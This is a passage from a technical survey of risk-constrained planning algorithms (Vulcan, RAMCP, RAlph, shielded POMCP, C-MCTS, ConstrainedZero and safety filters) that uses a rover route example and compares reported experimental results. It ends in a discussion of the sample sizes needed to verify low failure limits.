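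3. If the history fails, Vulcan deletes its last action. If no other action remains in that state, it also deletes the action that led there, and so on up the tree. The search then continues from the state where it made the last deletion.

Vulcan uses the exact risk of each action, which an ordinary simulator does not supply. In the rover example, it can therefore delete the route across the gap after the first simulated crossing that ends safely. It can never delete the coast route through bad luck, whereas a planner that prunes by the average number of simulated crashes can.

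There are many histories, but far fewer than there are policies. With three actions, two safe outcomes for each and five steps, there are 7,776 complete histories and about 6 × 10¹⁴ deterministic policies. Vulcan has to consider each history at most once.

When sampling ends, the best policy found may still contain outcomes that no simulation reached. A clean-up step evaluates the first unexplored state on each such branch and tests the history up to that point. If the history fails the test, Vulcan deletes the action that led to the unexplored state and switches to the next best action in the state where that action was taken. To finish quickly, Vulcan does not reconsider its choices further up the tree, even if the deletion has made another action better there.

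The clean-up guarantees the limit only for the explored part of the tree, as if the mission ended at its leaves. If the search stops early, the policy can lead to a state from which every continuation is too dangerous.

### Limits that rise with reward

Ayton and Williams consider a constant limit too crude for many missions. Their example is a vehicle collecting samples in the oceans of Jupiter's moon Europa. A strict limit keeps it away from obstacles even when the best samples lie beside them, while a loose limit lets it approach obstacles for a trivial gain. They replace the constant d with a function Δ(x), the highest acceptable failure probability for a policy with expected reward x. The function must not decrease as x rises, and it must be concave, so each further unit of reward justifies no more extra risk than the one before.

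Suppose the rover's operators choose Δ(x) = 0.012x. They then accept a risk of up to 0.048 for the safe route's reward of 4, 0.072 for the coast's reward of 6 and 0.12 for the gap's reward of 10. The gap's score of 0.111 is now within its limit, so Vulcan selects the gap.

For longer missions, the test compares the sequence execution risk of a history with Δ(f(h)), where f assigns a reward to the history. The average of f must not exceed the policy's expected reward. The proof takes three steps:

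P(failure) = E[ser(h)] ≤ E[Δ(f(h))] ≤ Δ(E[f(h)]) ≤ Δ(expected reward).

The first inequality is the test. The second is Jensen's inequality, by which the average value of a concave function is at most its value at the average input. The third holds because Δ does not decrease.

For f, Ayton and Williams add up the expected rewards of the actions in the history. Using the reward that the history actually earned would make the test too sensitive to bad luck. If one crossing in a hundred ended safely without finding anything to sample, that history would have a reward and a limit of zero, and Vulcan would delete the route. The drawback of using expected rewards is that the planner must evaluate every possible outcome of an action to calculate them.

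### Slot machines and an exploration vehicle

In Ayton and Williams's first experiment, a player has a fixed number of plays on three slot machines and learns how well each one pays. Each play has a probability between 0.0005 and 0.0015 of breaking the machine, which ends the game. The player can also stop and collect 0.25 for every play left. The limit on the failure probability is 0.002 times the expected reward.

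Ayton and Williams searched all histories to compute the policy that Vulcan would eventually reach. They compared it with the best deterministic policy, which they found with a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. With two plays, the policies earned the same. With three to eight plays, Vulcan's policy earned 2.2% to 3.3% less. The loss depended on the limit, and in a test with four plays it exceeded 6% for a few narrow ranges of limits. With six plays, the exhaustive search was about 600 times faster than the mixed-integer program.

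Sampling saved more time. With nine plays, the exhaustive search took about 18 minutes. After one minute, Vulcan's reward was on average within 0.08% of the exhaustive result, and nine times out of ten it had found the same policy.

RAO*, the forward search that uses estimates of reward and risk, was about twice as fast as Vulcan on problems with up to seven plays. With ten plays and a constant limit of 0.0125, RAO* took 3,515.9 seconds to find the optimal policy. Vulcan always returned a complete policy, with an action for every reachable history, when it had at least 310 seconds. These policies on average earned 1.2% less than the optimum.

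With less time, Vulcan often returned incomplete policies. Some of them appeared to earn more than later ones because they included actions that the search had not yet found to be too dangerous. The estimated reward could therefore fall as the search found more of the risk, although a rising estimate is normally a sign of progress in tree search.

The second experiment was closer to the Europa mission. A vehicle on a grid moves nine times, passing two obstacles, and takes a measurement after each move. With eight directions and four possible results per move, there are 32⁹, or about 3.5 × 10¹³, histories. The vehicle becomes less certain of its position as it moves, and each measurement changes its predictions for nearby places, so the order of its moves matters.

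After planning for 180 seconds, Vulcan produced a policy that took the agent through a narrow gap between the obstacles when earlier measurements were high, and turned it away when they were low. The experiment shows that Vulcan can produce a sensible plan for a problem of this size, but Ayton and Williams give no optimal policy to compare it with.

### A linear program on the tree

Reinforcement learning and tree search usually return one preferred action, but randomising between actions may be the best way to meet a limit. RAMCP (risk-aware POMCP), the algorithm in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, can randomise. It searches with POMCP's rule, which ignores risk, and then solves a linear program on part of the tree.

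RAMCP defines failure as a total reward below a threshold τ. A gambler, for example, may want to maximise expected profit while keeping the probability of a heavy loss below 10%. If a lost rover earns nothing and every successful crossing earns something, a small positive threshold makes failure the same as losing the rover.

The algorithm keeps an upper bound U on the lowest risk achievable from each history. The bound starts at 1, as if everything would fail. When a simulation ends with a total reward of at least τ, RAMCP stores its history in a separate "explicit tree", gives the final node a bound of 0, and updates the bounds on the way back to the root:

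U(h,a) = 1 − Σₒ P(o|h,a) (1 − U(hao)), and U(h) = minₐ U(h,a).

An outcome lowers the bound only once a simulation has succeeded after it. In the rover example, one safe crossing of the coast lowers that route's bound from 1 to 1 − 0.96 = 0.04, and one safe crossing of the gap lowers its bound to 0.10. RAMCP needs so few samples here because it uses the exact probability of each observation. Like Vulcan, it therefore cannot run on a simulator alone.

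The upper bound counts unexplored outcomes as failures, while RAO* can underestimate their risk. In one small example with a risk limit of 2/3, RAO* stops early with an estimated risk of 1/4 for a policy whose true risk is at least 3/4.

After the search phase, RAMCP treats the explicit tree as a small constrained MDP. It solves the linear program for visit frequencies on this tree, counting any history not shown to succeed as a failure. Rewards beyond the tree come from the simulations. For the rover, the solution is the coin toss between the safe route and the gap.

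After each action, RAMCP subtracts the reward just received from the threshold and adjusts the result for the discount. The new risk limit is the risk that the linear program allotted to the action taken and the observation received, whereas CC-POMCP's rule does not distinguish between observations.

If the bound at the root is still above the limit, RAMCP takes the action with the lowest bound, and it can report that it has not found a policy within the limit. The probability of failure over the rest of the run is at most max(u, α), where u is the root's bound after the first search phase and α is the limit. This guarantee holds however short the search was, but it is weak when u is close to 1. The proof that the expected reward converges to the optimum relies on the 2006 analysis of UCT, as POMCP's proof does.

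In the experiments, a robot moved through a maze without exact information about its position and could attempt tasks that might bring a reward or a penalty. RAMCP had five seconds of planning time before the first move and a tenth of a second before each later one. In a maze with 67,584 states and a risk limit of 0.41, it earned an average reward of 1,166.8, compared with 645.0 when restricted to deterministic policies. In a smaller maze with a limit of 0.3, it earned 695.8 with randomisation and 107.5 without. Randomising can therefore increase the reward far more than it does for the rover, at least when the risk limit is this loose.

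Lower limits generally reduced the reward, but the trend was uneven because the search sometimes ran out of time. Most of the computation went into finding exact beliefs for the explicit tree. Approximating the beliefs with particles would be faster but would weaken the guarantee.

### Replacing exact risks with predictions

*Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) introduced RAlph, a planner that gives up the guarantee in order to handle larger problems. RAlph is based on AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines tree search with a learned evaluation of positions. For each state, RAlph's predictor estimates the future reward, the probability of failure and how likely each action is to be chosen. The search uses these estimates at the leaves of the tree, where other planners run rollouts.

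RAlph then solves a linear program on the tree. If x(h) is the probability that the policy reaches leaf h and r(h) is the predicted risk from there, the program requires

Σ x(h) r(h) ≤ d.

The result is a randomised policy whose estimated risk stays within the limit. If no such policy exists, RAlph raises the limit to the lowest risk achievable in the tree. During training, it tries actions that are less attractive under the linear program, but it normally adjusts their probabilities so that the estimated risk stays within the limit.

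The limit again depends on what has happened so far. If the limit is 0.6 and the planner survives an action that fails with probability 0.5, the new limit is (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.2.

RAlph calculates how much risk the other outcomes use by assuming that the planner would take the lowest achievable risk in each. This can permit too much risk overall. If an action has two equally likely outcomes and the planner can continue from either without risk, a limit of 0.05 becomes 0.10 whichever occurs. A planner that used the new limit in both cases would have an overall risk of 0.10. RAMCP avoids this by reserving a share of the limit for each outcome in advance.

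Brázdil and colleagues compared RAlph with a version of RAMCP they had adapted to failure states. In the mazes, a robot collects gold and avoids traps that may destroy it. In the random walk, a gambler chooses between a safer and a riskier bet, and fails by running out of money. Each planner had an hour to complete 1,000 runs, not counting RAlph's training.

| Problem | States | Limit | RAMCP: reward | RAMCP: risk | RAlph: reward | RAlph: risk |
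|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 1 | 20 | 0.10 | 30.8 | 0.082 | 46.8 | 0.094 |
| Maze 2 | 44 | 0.10 | timed out | – | 65.8 | 0.075 |
| Maze 3 | 1,136 | 0.10 | 93.2 | 0.649 | 281.7 | 0.001 |
| Maze 4 | 6,553,600 | 0.10 | timed out | – | 1,311.1 | 0.062 |
| Random walk | 50 | 0.05 | 17.8 | 0.234 | 23.3 | 0.035 |
| Random walk | 200 | 0.05 | timed out | – | 97.3 | 0.007 |

RAlph stayed within the limit on every problem, although it had no guarantee of doing so. RAMCP exceeded the limit by a wide margin on the third maze, and its risk there was still 0.411 with five times as many simulations per move. This is consistent with its theorem, which guarantees little when the search has found few successful histories. RAMCP starts without any knowledge of the maze and often hits walls or goes in circles, while RAlph had up to 14 minutes of training on each problem.

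In one small maze with a risk limit of zero, an agent taking the direct route to the gold could slip into a trap. RAlph learned to circle through four safe cells until a random slip carried it past the danger. On the random walk, it placed the safer bet when the gambler was poor and usually the riskier one otherwise.

The predictor in these experiments was a table with a separate entry for each state, so it could learn only about visited states. A neural network could generalise to new states, but its predictions of risk might be wrong in states where nobody had tested them.

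### Routes with random travel times

Vulcan, RAMCP and RAlph need the probabilities of an action's outcomes. A planner with only a simulator can instead estimate each action's failure probability from samples and reject actions whose estimate is too high. *Solving Stochastic Orienteering Problems with Chance Constraints Using Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Carpin and Thayer, 2022) applied this idea to a routing problem, and Carpin (2024) developed it further in a journal article with the same title.

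In an orienteering problem, a robot travels between places that each have a reward and must reach a final destination before its budget of time or energy runs out. It usually cannot visit every place. Carpin's example is a robot that collects soil samples in a Californian vineyard with more than 55,000 vines. Travel times are random, and a robot that runs out of energy has to be recovered, so the probability of exceeding the budget must be at most d.

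Carpin and Thayer previously solved this as a constrained MDP, but they had to divide time into intervals. Short intervals made the model very large, and long ones made it inaccurate. Tree search can work with continuous travel times because it only needs to sample them.

For each possible next stop a, the tree stores an estimated reward Q(a), an estimated failure probability F(a) and a visit count N(a). The search follows the stop with the highest value of

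Q(a)(1 − F(a)) + z √( ln t / N(a) ),

where t is the total number of visits to the stops available at that point and z sets the weight of exploration. At a new node, the planner simulates 100 ways of completing the trip, choosing stops partly at random and partly by their reward per unit of travel time. F(a) is the share of these trips that exceed the budget.

Each node keeps the figures for one route, because averaging all the results on the way back up the tree would mix good routes with bad ones. If the stored route is within the limit, a new one replaces it only if it is also within the limit and has a higher reward. If the stored route exceeds the limit, any route with a lower failure probability replaces it. When the search ends, the planner moves to the stop with the highest reward among those with F(a) ≤ d. If no stop meets the limit, it goes straight to the destination. After each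 move, it subtracts the actual travel time from the budget and plans again.

The selection rule can direct much of the search to actions that the planner is not allowed to take. For the rover, before the exploration bonus, the gap would score 10 × 0.9 = 9, the coast 5.76 and the safe route 4. Most simulations would go through the gap, even though the planner would have to choose the coast in the end.

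Estimating risk from 100 trips can also lead a planner to accept dangerous routes. A route with a true failure probability of 0.13 appears to meet a limit of 0.10 almost a quarter of the time. A search that compares many routes and keeps the most rewarding one that passes will probably sometimes choose a route that passed by mistake. Carpin bounds the probability that the planner rejects the best permissible stop and the probability that it prefers a less rewarding one. Neither bound covers a stop that is too risky but appears safe.

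Haviv's difficulty also returns, because the planner reapplies the same limit after each move. After a quick first leg, it may add stops until the risk is back at the limit, even when trips with a slow first leg already use up all the risk allowed overall.

In their 2022 experiments, Carpin and Thayer placed the stops at random in a square and found that tree search nearly always earned more reward than their earlier planner. With 30 stops, a budget of 2 and a failure-rate limit of 0.05, tree search earned 5.37 and the earlier planner earned 2.36. With ten stops and a budget of 3, the two earned almost the same, since there was usually time to visit every stop. Both planners kept the average failure rate within the limit.

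Carpin then compared the search with a mixed-integer program that fixes the whole route in advance. The program usually ran until its time limit of about ten minutes. The table gives the results for five maps from research on the travelling salesman problem, with a failure limit of 0.05.

| Stops | Reward relative to the program | Failure rate of the search | Time: search | Time: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
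| 16 | 98% | 0.05 | 2.4 s | 374 s |
| 22 | 92% | 0.02 | 3.2 s | 601 s |
| 48 | 77% | 0.08 | 7.7 s | 601 s |
| 52 | 77% | 0.06 | 8.0 s | 601 s |
| 70 | 72% | 0.02 | 11.5 s | 629 s |

The search was at least 50 times faster, but lost more reward on larger maps. Its failure rate was above the limit on two of the maps. Each rate comes from 100 runs, too few to reliably distinguish a true risk of 0.08 from one of 0.05. The mixed-integer program also estimates risk from samples, and its failure rate exceeded 0.05 on four of the five maps.

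Rollouts can take up 99% of the planning time. *Solving Stochastic Orienteering Problems with Chance Constraints* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2024) replaced them with a neural network that predicts Q and F for all the next stops at once. The network was trained on maps with 20, 30 and 40 stops and a failure limit of 0.10. On new maps with 40 stops, it planned a trip in 0.45 seconds, while the search that produced its training data took 71 seconds. Its reward was 4% lower than the search's, and its failure rate was 13%, compared with 11% for the search.

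On maps larger than those it was trained on, the network earned at least as much reward as that search but often underestimated the risk.

| Stops | Failure rate with a limit of 0.10 | Stricter limit given to the planner | Failure rate with the stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18% | 0.075 | 6% |
| 60 | 30% | 0.06 | 8% |
| 70 | 40% | 0.075 | 7% |

Zuzuárregui and Carpin attribute the errors to the function that produces the network's risk estimate. The training data may also have contributed, since it included only trips that stayed within the budget. A stricter limit brought the failure rate back below 10%, but the right limit could not be predicted from the size of the map. Users would have to find it by simulating many complete trips and counting the failures.

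## Removing unsafe actions from the search, 2018 to 2026

A planner that estimates risk and reward in the same search may have to choose an action while both estimates are still rough. Several planners avoid this by using a separate component to judge safety and searching only among the actions it allows. Some build that component from a formal model before the mission, and others train it on simulated runs.

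### Computing the allowed actions

A shield removes actions that could lead to a violation of a safety rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues computed shields for programs that learn by trial and error, but a tree search can use them in the same way.

The computation treats planning as a game against an opponent who picks the outcome of each action. The opponent may pick any possible outcome, however unlikely. The algorithm starts with all states that obey the rule. It removes every state in which each available action could lead outside the set, and repeats this until nothing more drops out. The remaining states form the winning region W, and the shield allows

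A(s) = { a : every possible next state after a is in W }.

Every state in W has at least one allowed action, so a planner that starts in W never breaks the rule or runs out of actions. A car speeding towards a cliff leaves W as soon as it can no longer stop before the edge.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening it can add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93. Closing it can drain 3 litres before it can open again, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4.

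The shield needs a model of which outcomes are possible, but no probabilities or rewards. The model can be coarse: for the tank, it leaves out the heater's energy use, which the learner has to minimise, and the resulting game has only 602 states. But the model must include every outcome that can occur in reality, because the guarantee fails if the tank ever fills faster than the model allows.

Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that the shield blocks no more actions than it has to. It removes an action only if some process consistent with the model could then break the rule, whatever the learner did next. A coarser model is consistent with more processes, so the shield blocks more actions. In tests on grid worlds, a simulated car, the tank and an Atari game, shielded learners kept to the rules even during training, and most learned faster than unshielded ones.

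For the rover, a shield against crashes leaves only the safe route, because a crash is possible on the other two. Such a shield enforces a limit of zero, even though the operators allow 0.05.

### Logical advice in Pac-Man

Some games have too many states for anyone to compute a winning region. Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and Raskin (2020), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs*, check safety during the search instead, and only for the next few steps. The user writes the rule as a logical formula about paths, such as "Pac-Man never touches a ghost". At each node, the selection step keeps an action a₀ only if

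for every next state s₁ there is an action a₁ such that for every next state s₂ there is an action a₂ … and the whole path obeys the rule.

A general-purpose solver for logical formulas of this form checks whether the statement is true. For the rollouts, another solver draws random paths that obey the rule. These paths exclude unlucky ghost moves as well as bad moves by Pac-Man, so a rollout estimates a position's value if Pac-Man survives.

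Busatto-Gaston and colleagues proved that the search still converges to the optimal value if the planner can enforce the selection rule whatever happens and some optimal policy obeys it. The rollouts can follow any rule because they only supply a starting estimate for each new node. The proof builds on the 2006 analysis of UCT, so the gap in that analysis affects it too. The condition on optimal policies holds when losing carries a large enough penalty. It fails for the rover because the most rewarding route is through the gap, so the search would converge to the safe route instead.

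In the experiments, Pac-Man won by eating all 25 food pellets. The search looked ten steps ahead and ran 100 simulations per move, with 100 rollouts from each new node. The table shows the share of 100 games won.

| Grid and ghosts | Plain search | Advice in selection | Advice in rollouts | Both | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 21, four random | 17% | 25% | 71% | 85% | 44% |
| 9 × 21, three random, one chasing | 11% | 16% | 27% | 33% | 24% |
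| 27 × 28, four random | 1% | – | – | 95% | – |

Using both kinds of advice made each move about three times slower. When plain search got the same time on the small grid with random ghosts, its win rate rose only to 26%.

Most of the improvement came from the rollouts, which carry no safety guarantee. The selection step's guarantee is limited because it checks only three steps ahead. If no action is safe for that long, which can happen when several ghosts trap Pac-Man from both sides, the planner drops the advice and considers every action. With both kinds of advice, Pac-Man still lost 15% of games on the small grid with random ghosts.

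### Shielded POMCP

Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, added shields to POMCP, the planner for hidden states. They require the planner to reach a goal with probability one and to enter unsafe states with probability zero. For this requirement, the shield needs only the belief's support, the set of states with probability above zero, and not the exact probabilities.

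Their method takes the winning region, now a set of supports, from *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020). A planner that stays in this region avoids every unsafe state but might never reach the goal. Junges and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the policy always gives every allowed action a positive probability.

In one of Sheng and colleagues' examples, a robot on slippery ground moves one square with probability 0.8 and two squares with probability 0.2. Its particles place it in either the second or the third square of a row, and the fifth square contains an obstacle. The shield blocks a move towards the obstacle because the robot could slide into it from the third square.

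The planner can apply the shield only to its next action, at the root of the tree, or to every action in every simulation. Shielding only the root is enough to keep the robot safe, but the simulations may still pass through obstacles, so the search can favour a route that the shield will block later.

For large models, Sheng and colleagues divide the grid into rooms and compute a winning region for each. They start with the room that contains the goal and work outwards, using the safe entrances of each finished room as targets for its neighbours. The result can exclude some safe states, such as a square whose only safe route passes through a neighbouring room and back. But dividing the grid made it feasible to solve the largest problem below, which has 1.2 million states. The computation for the undivided grid did not finish within an hour.

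In *refuel*, a robot must reach a target without hitting obstacles or running out of energy. In this version of *rocksample*, the robot must avoid sampling dangerous rocks. Reaching the target earns a reward of 1,000. The table gives averages over ten runs with the room-by-room shields.

| Problem | States | No shield: reward | No shield: unsafe visits | Shield at root: reward | Shield throughout: reward |
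|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel, 6 × 6 | 272 | 861 | 20.4 | 913 | 918 |
| Refuel, 12 × 12 | 1,081 | −199 | 192.1 | −248 | 934 |
| Rocksample, 8 × 8 | 37,000 | 1,013 | 0.5 | 407 | 1,092 |
| Rocksample, 9 × 9 | 1,200,000 | 1,008 | 1.9 | −119 | 540 |

No shielded planner entered an unsafe state. On the larger *refuel* grid, the shield also helped the search find the target, because it removed futures not worth exploring. On the largest *rocksample* grid, the shield reduced the reward by almost half.

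The winning region is exact, but the planner uses sampled particles to check actions against it. At the root, it simulates each action from every particle and checks where the particles end up, so it can miss a rare unsafe outcome, as POMCP's belief can miss a rare state. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the particles may not include every unsafe state and recommend using enough particles. The model behind the winning region already lists every possible outcome, so a planner could look the outcomes up instead of sampling them.

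### C-MCTS and its safety critic

When there is a simulator but no formal model, a planner can learn which actions are unsafe. C-MCTS, the planner of Parthasarathy and colleagues, uses a safety critic, a group of neural networks that predict the future cost of each action. The method assumes two simulators. A fast, rough one serves for planning during the mission, and a detailed one, too slow for that, serves for training. Training repeats three steps:

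1. The planner runs tree search with the reward R − λC and carries out its decisions in the detailed simulator. It adjusts λ after each round until the average cost is just below the limit.
2. It trains the networks on the runs from every value of λ, which include both cautious and reckless behaviour. Each network learns to predict the cost of the next step plus its own discounted prediction for the step after that. This target varies less than the total cost of a whole run, which CC-MCP averages.
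3. It tests the search with the new critic. If the average cost is still too high, it gathers more runs and trains again.

During the mission there is no multiplier. When the search reaches a leaf after t steps that have cost C_path, it cuts an action a if

C_path + γᵗ Q̂(s,a) > d,

where Q̂ is the average of the networks' predictions. Like pruning by sampled averages, an accurate critic would cut the rover's gap and so miss the coin toss. But a few unlucky simulations could not remove the coast, because the critic's predictions do not change during the search.

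Parthasarathy and colleagues compared C-MCTS with CC-MCP on their version of *rocksample*, where only the sensor has a cost. With about a thousand simulations per move, C-MCTS earned rewards of 13.93, 11.0 and 7.14 on the three smaller grids, which are 2%, 12% and 36% higher than those of CC-MCP with a million simulations. The average cost of C-MCTS was closer to the limit, but fewer of its runs exceeded the limit.

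The simulation counts leave out training, which C-MCTS needs but CC-MCP does not. Ordinary tree search, given the best λ in advance, also earned more reward than CC-MCP, although many of the tree search runs went over the limit. Much of CC-MCP's disadvantage therefore probably comes from having to find λ while it plans.

The networks' predictions tend to differ in situations unlike their training data. When the standard deviation across the networks exceeds a threshold, C-MCTS discards the prediction and keeps the action in the tree. A low threshold therefore makes the planner less safe. In 100 runs on the 7-by-7 grid, a threshold of 0.1 discarded most predictions, and the average cost exceeded the limit. With a threshold of 0.5, the average cost stayed within the limit, and far fewer runs exceeded it. The rule gives the least protection in unfamiliar states, where there is also the least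 evidence that an action is safe.

Errors in the detailed simulator carry over to the critic. Parthasarathy and colleagues trained critics in simulators that overstated the accuracy of the rover's sensor, by up to 11.7% in one case and up to 32.5% in the other. The larger error led to more violations, presumably because the critic underestimated how many measurements the rover needed. Looking too few steps ahead during training also caused violations, because the critic then learned the costs of a poor policy.

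In the Safe Gridworld test, an agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid to a goal and must never enter certain unsafe squares. In eight squares along the top, wind pushes it down with probability 0.3. The planning simulator had no wind, while the critic's training simulator had wind with probability 0.25. Over 100 runs, CC-MCP sometimes took the windy route and entered unsafe squares, while C-MCTS always took the other route and never entered one.

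CC-MCP had no information about the wind, so this test mainly shows the value of the second simulator. The critic's slightly wrong probability did little harm. Because the cost limit was zero, the agent would avoid the top row as long as the critic learned that the wind could push it into danger.

### ConstrainedZero and its adaptive threshold

C-MCTS limits expected cost when the planner can observe the state. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) uses a network to limit the probability of failure when the state is hidden. Like RAlph's predictor, the network predicts future reward, promising actions and the probability of failure, but its input is a summary of the belief, such as the mean and spread of the possible positions. To train the network, the planner completes many simulated missions and labels each step 1 if the mission failed at that step or later, and 0 otherwise.

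The search, called Δ-MCTS, estimates the failure probability of an action as

p + δ(1 − p)p′,

where p is the probability of failing at this step, p′ is the estimate for the steps that follow, and δ is a discount. It averages these values over its simulations to get F(b,a). Among the actions whose F is within a threshold, it follows the one with the best combination of estimated reward and exploration bonus.

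A fixed threshold can rule out every action, so Δ-MCTS gives each belief b its own threshold Δ(b). This starts at the user's limit d, and after each simulation through b the search updates it:

Δ(b) ← Δ(b) + η(e − d).

Here e is 1 if the estimated risk of the latest action is above the threshold and 0 otherwise, and η is a small step size. If Δ(b) is then outside the range between the lowest and highest F among the actions tried, the search moves it into that range, so at least one action always qualifies. The search selects actions using the larger of Δ(b) and d, so adaptation can loosen the user's limit but never tighten it.

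With the usual three routes and a limit of 0.05, the rover would take the coast. If the safe route were closed and the limit were 0.03, the threshold would rise to 0.04 and the rover would still take the coast.

The update comes from a statistical method called adaptive conformal inference. Its guarantee covers how often e equals 1, not how often the mission fails. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the actual safety level may differ from the target, and rely on experiments to show that it stays close.

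They tested three problems. In LightDark, an agent unsure of its position must stop near the origin, and stopping anywhere else is a failure. In the second problem, an aircraft must avoid a near-collision while issuing few alerts and changing direction as little as possible. The third is the carbon storage problem Spillpoint, where any leak is a failure. Each entry below gives the failure rate over 100 runs, followed by the average reward.

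| Version | LightDark, limit 0.01 | Aircraft, limit 0.01 | Carbon storage, limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | 0.01; 13.07 | 0.00; −0.74 | 0.05; 2.62 |
| Fixed threshold | 0.66; 27.47 | 0.03; −1.00 | 0.69; 6.18 |
| Search without the network | 0.01; 1.86 | 0.32; 0.00 | 1.00; 6.87 |
| Network's preferred action, no search | 0.01; 12.88 | 0.00; −0.86 | 0.06; 2.45 |

The fixed threshold led to far more failures than the adaptive one, even though it is never looser. This is probably because the selection rule scores every action zero when none meets the fixed threshold, so neither risk nor reward guides the search. The network then learns from those runs. With the adaptive threshold, the safest available action still qualifies. In LightDark, too large a step size loosened the adaptive threshold quickly and increased both reward and risk.

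The network alone did almost as well as the full planner, so training accounts for most of the performance on these problems. The failure rates are also uncertain. A policy with a true risk of 0.03 has about a one-in-five chance of failing at most once in 100 runs, so the LightDark result does not show that the risk is within 0.01.

Moss and colleagues also compared ConstrainedZero with BetaZero, an earlier version that subtracts a penalty for failure. They tried penalties from 10 to 1,000 in LightDark, and none gave as good a combination of reward and safety as ConstrainedZero.

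### A separate safety controller

The planners above consider safety only when they choose an action. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova argue in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) that a robot needs to correct dangerous movements many times a second, but must plan much further ahead to reach a goal. Shortening the time steps in a tree search lets the robot react faster but reduces how far ahead it can plan.

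The method uses three controllers. One steers the robot's estimated position towards the goal. Another, trained by reinforcement learning, changes the course when the robot needs to find out where it is. The third is a safety filter, which replaces each proposed movement with the closest one that meets its safety criterion.

The filter represents the robot's possible positions with particles. It ranks them by how close each has come to the unsafe area since the last measurement and sets aside roughly the worst fraction δ. It then finds the smallest change to the proposed movement that keeps all the others out of the unsafe area. On a robot floating on air bearings, the filter solved this small optimisation problem 50 times a second with 8,000 particles.

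The robot stays safe between two measurements with probability at least 1 − δ, assuming that the filter can always find a suitable movement and that no new measurement suddenly places too much of the belief in the unsafe area. Over M measurements, the guarantee weakens to (1 − δ)^M. With δ = 0.01 and five measurements a second, it falls to about 61% after ten seconds. In a test where the robot located itself by bumping into walls, Vahs and colleagues had to set δ to 0.1 to get the robot to move. This lowers the ten-second guarantee to 0.5%, although the robot stayed safe in 97% of runs at the better settings.

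The main comparison used two problems in which the robot has to move away from the goal to locate itself. In LightDark, the best place for the robot to locate itself is right beside the unsafe area. In Antenna, the robot measures its distance from an antenna. The tree searches compared were CPOMCPOW and CPFT-DPW, the constrained version of PFT-DPW. The table gives the share of 100 runs in which the robot stayed safe, and the share in which it also reached the goal.

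| Method | LightDark: safe | LightDark: safe and reached goal | Antenna: safe | Antenna: safe and reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPOMCPOW, steps of 1 s | 69% | 40% | – | – |
| CPOMCPOW, steps of 0.1 s | 86% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| CPFT-DPW, steps of 1 s | 35% | 35% | – | – |
| CPFT-DPW, steps of 0.1 s | 79% | 56% | 99% | 0% |
| Goal controller alone | 100% | 51% | 37% | 33% |
| Goal controller and filter | 100% | 51% | 98% | 5% |
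| Goal and information controllers, no filter | 3% | 3% | 41% | 40% |
| All three controllers | 100% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

Shorter steps made both tree searches safer in LightDark but less likely to reach the goal, as expected from the argument. The comparison still favours the three controllers. The information controller had trained in each environment, while the tree searches had to plan from scratch. The searches also limited an expected cost based on distance from the unsafe area, rather than the probability of entering it.

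In Antenna, adding the filter to the goal controller raised the share of safe runs from 37% to 98%, but the robot then rarely reached the goal because the filter only corrects movements and cannot plan a detour to gather information. Even with all three controllers, a robot in the wall-bumping test sometimes stood still because the filter blocked every move towards the goal. Vahs and colleagues freed the robot from one such deadlock by switching to the most informative direction after a second without progress, but they have no proof that this always works.

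A search that weighs reward and risk together can plan around such obstacles. Suppose the rover has to stop to use its camera, and a goal controller always steers toward the gap. A filter with the operators' limit would block the crossing, because its risk of 0.10 exceeds the limit, and the rover would stay where it was. A search can find a plan that stops to look first, because the crossing is within the limit after a report of "firm". It can also allow more risk where the reward is high and less elsewhere, whereas the filter applies the same limit whatever the reward.

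## How many samples a safety limit requires, 2022 to 2026

A search that weighs risk against reward must estimate the risk, which takes many simulations when the risk is close to the limit. The rover's coast has a failure probability of 0.04, and the operators' limit is 0.05. After n simulated crossings, the estimated risk has a standard error of √(0.04 × 0.96 / n). For two standard errors to fit within the 0.01 gap between the risk and the limit, n has to be about 1,500. With only 100 crossings, the estimated risk exceeds the limit about one time in five.

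For the same margin of 0.01, the earlier Hoeffding formula requires about 18,400 crossings. This is higher than 1,500 because the inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, including a fair coin toss, which has 6.5 times the variance of a 4% risk. The figure of 1,500 assumes that the failure rate is already known to be near 0.04 and that the errors follow a normal distribution.

### Rare failures

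The limit on the probability of a serious accident is usually much lower than 0.05, so a simulation may produce no failures. If the true failure probability is p, all n runs succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on p. Confirming a limit of 0.05 takes 59 runs without a failure, and confirming a limit of one in a million takes about three million. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

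A policy has to be much safer than the limit to pass this test reliably. The chance of completing the three million runs without a failure is 22% if the policy's true risk is half the limit, and 74% if it is a tenth of the limit. Measuring a small risk takes even more runs than bounding it. A standard error of 10% of the true value requires about 100 failures, which means about 100 million runs if the risk is one in a million.

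Importance sampling can reduce these numbers sharply. Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *CC-VPSTO*, a paper on robot motion planning, mention it as a remedy for the large samples that low limits require. The method simulates a changed world in which failures are common, then corrects for the change by giving each run a weight:

weight = (probability of the run in the original world) / (probability of the run in the changed world).

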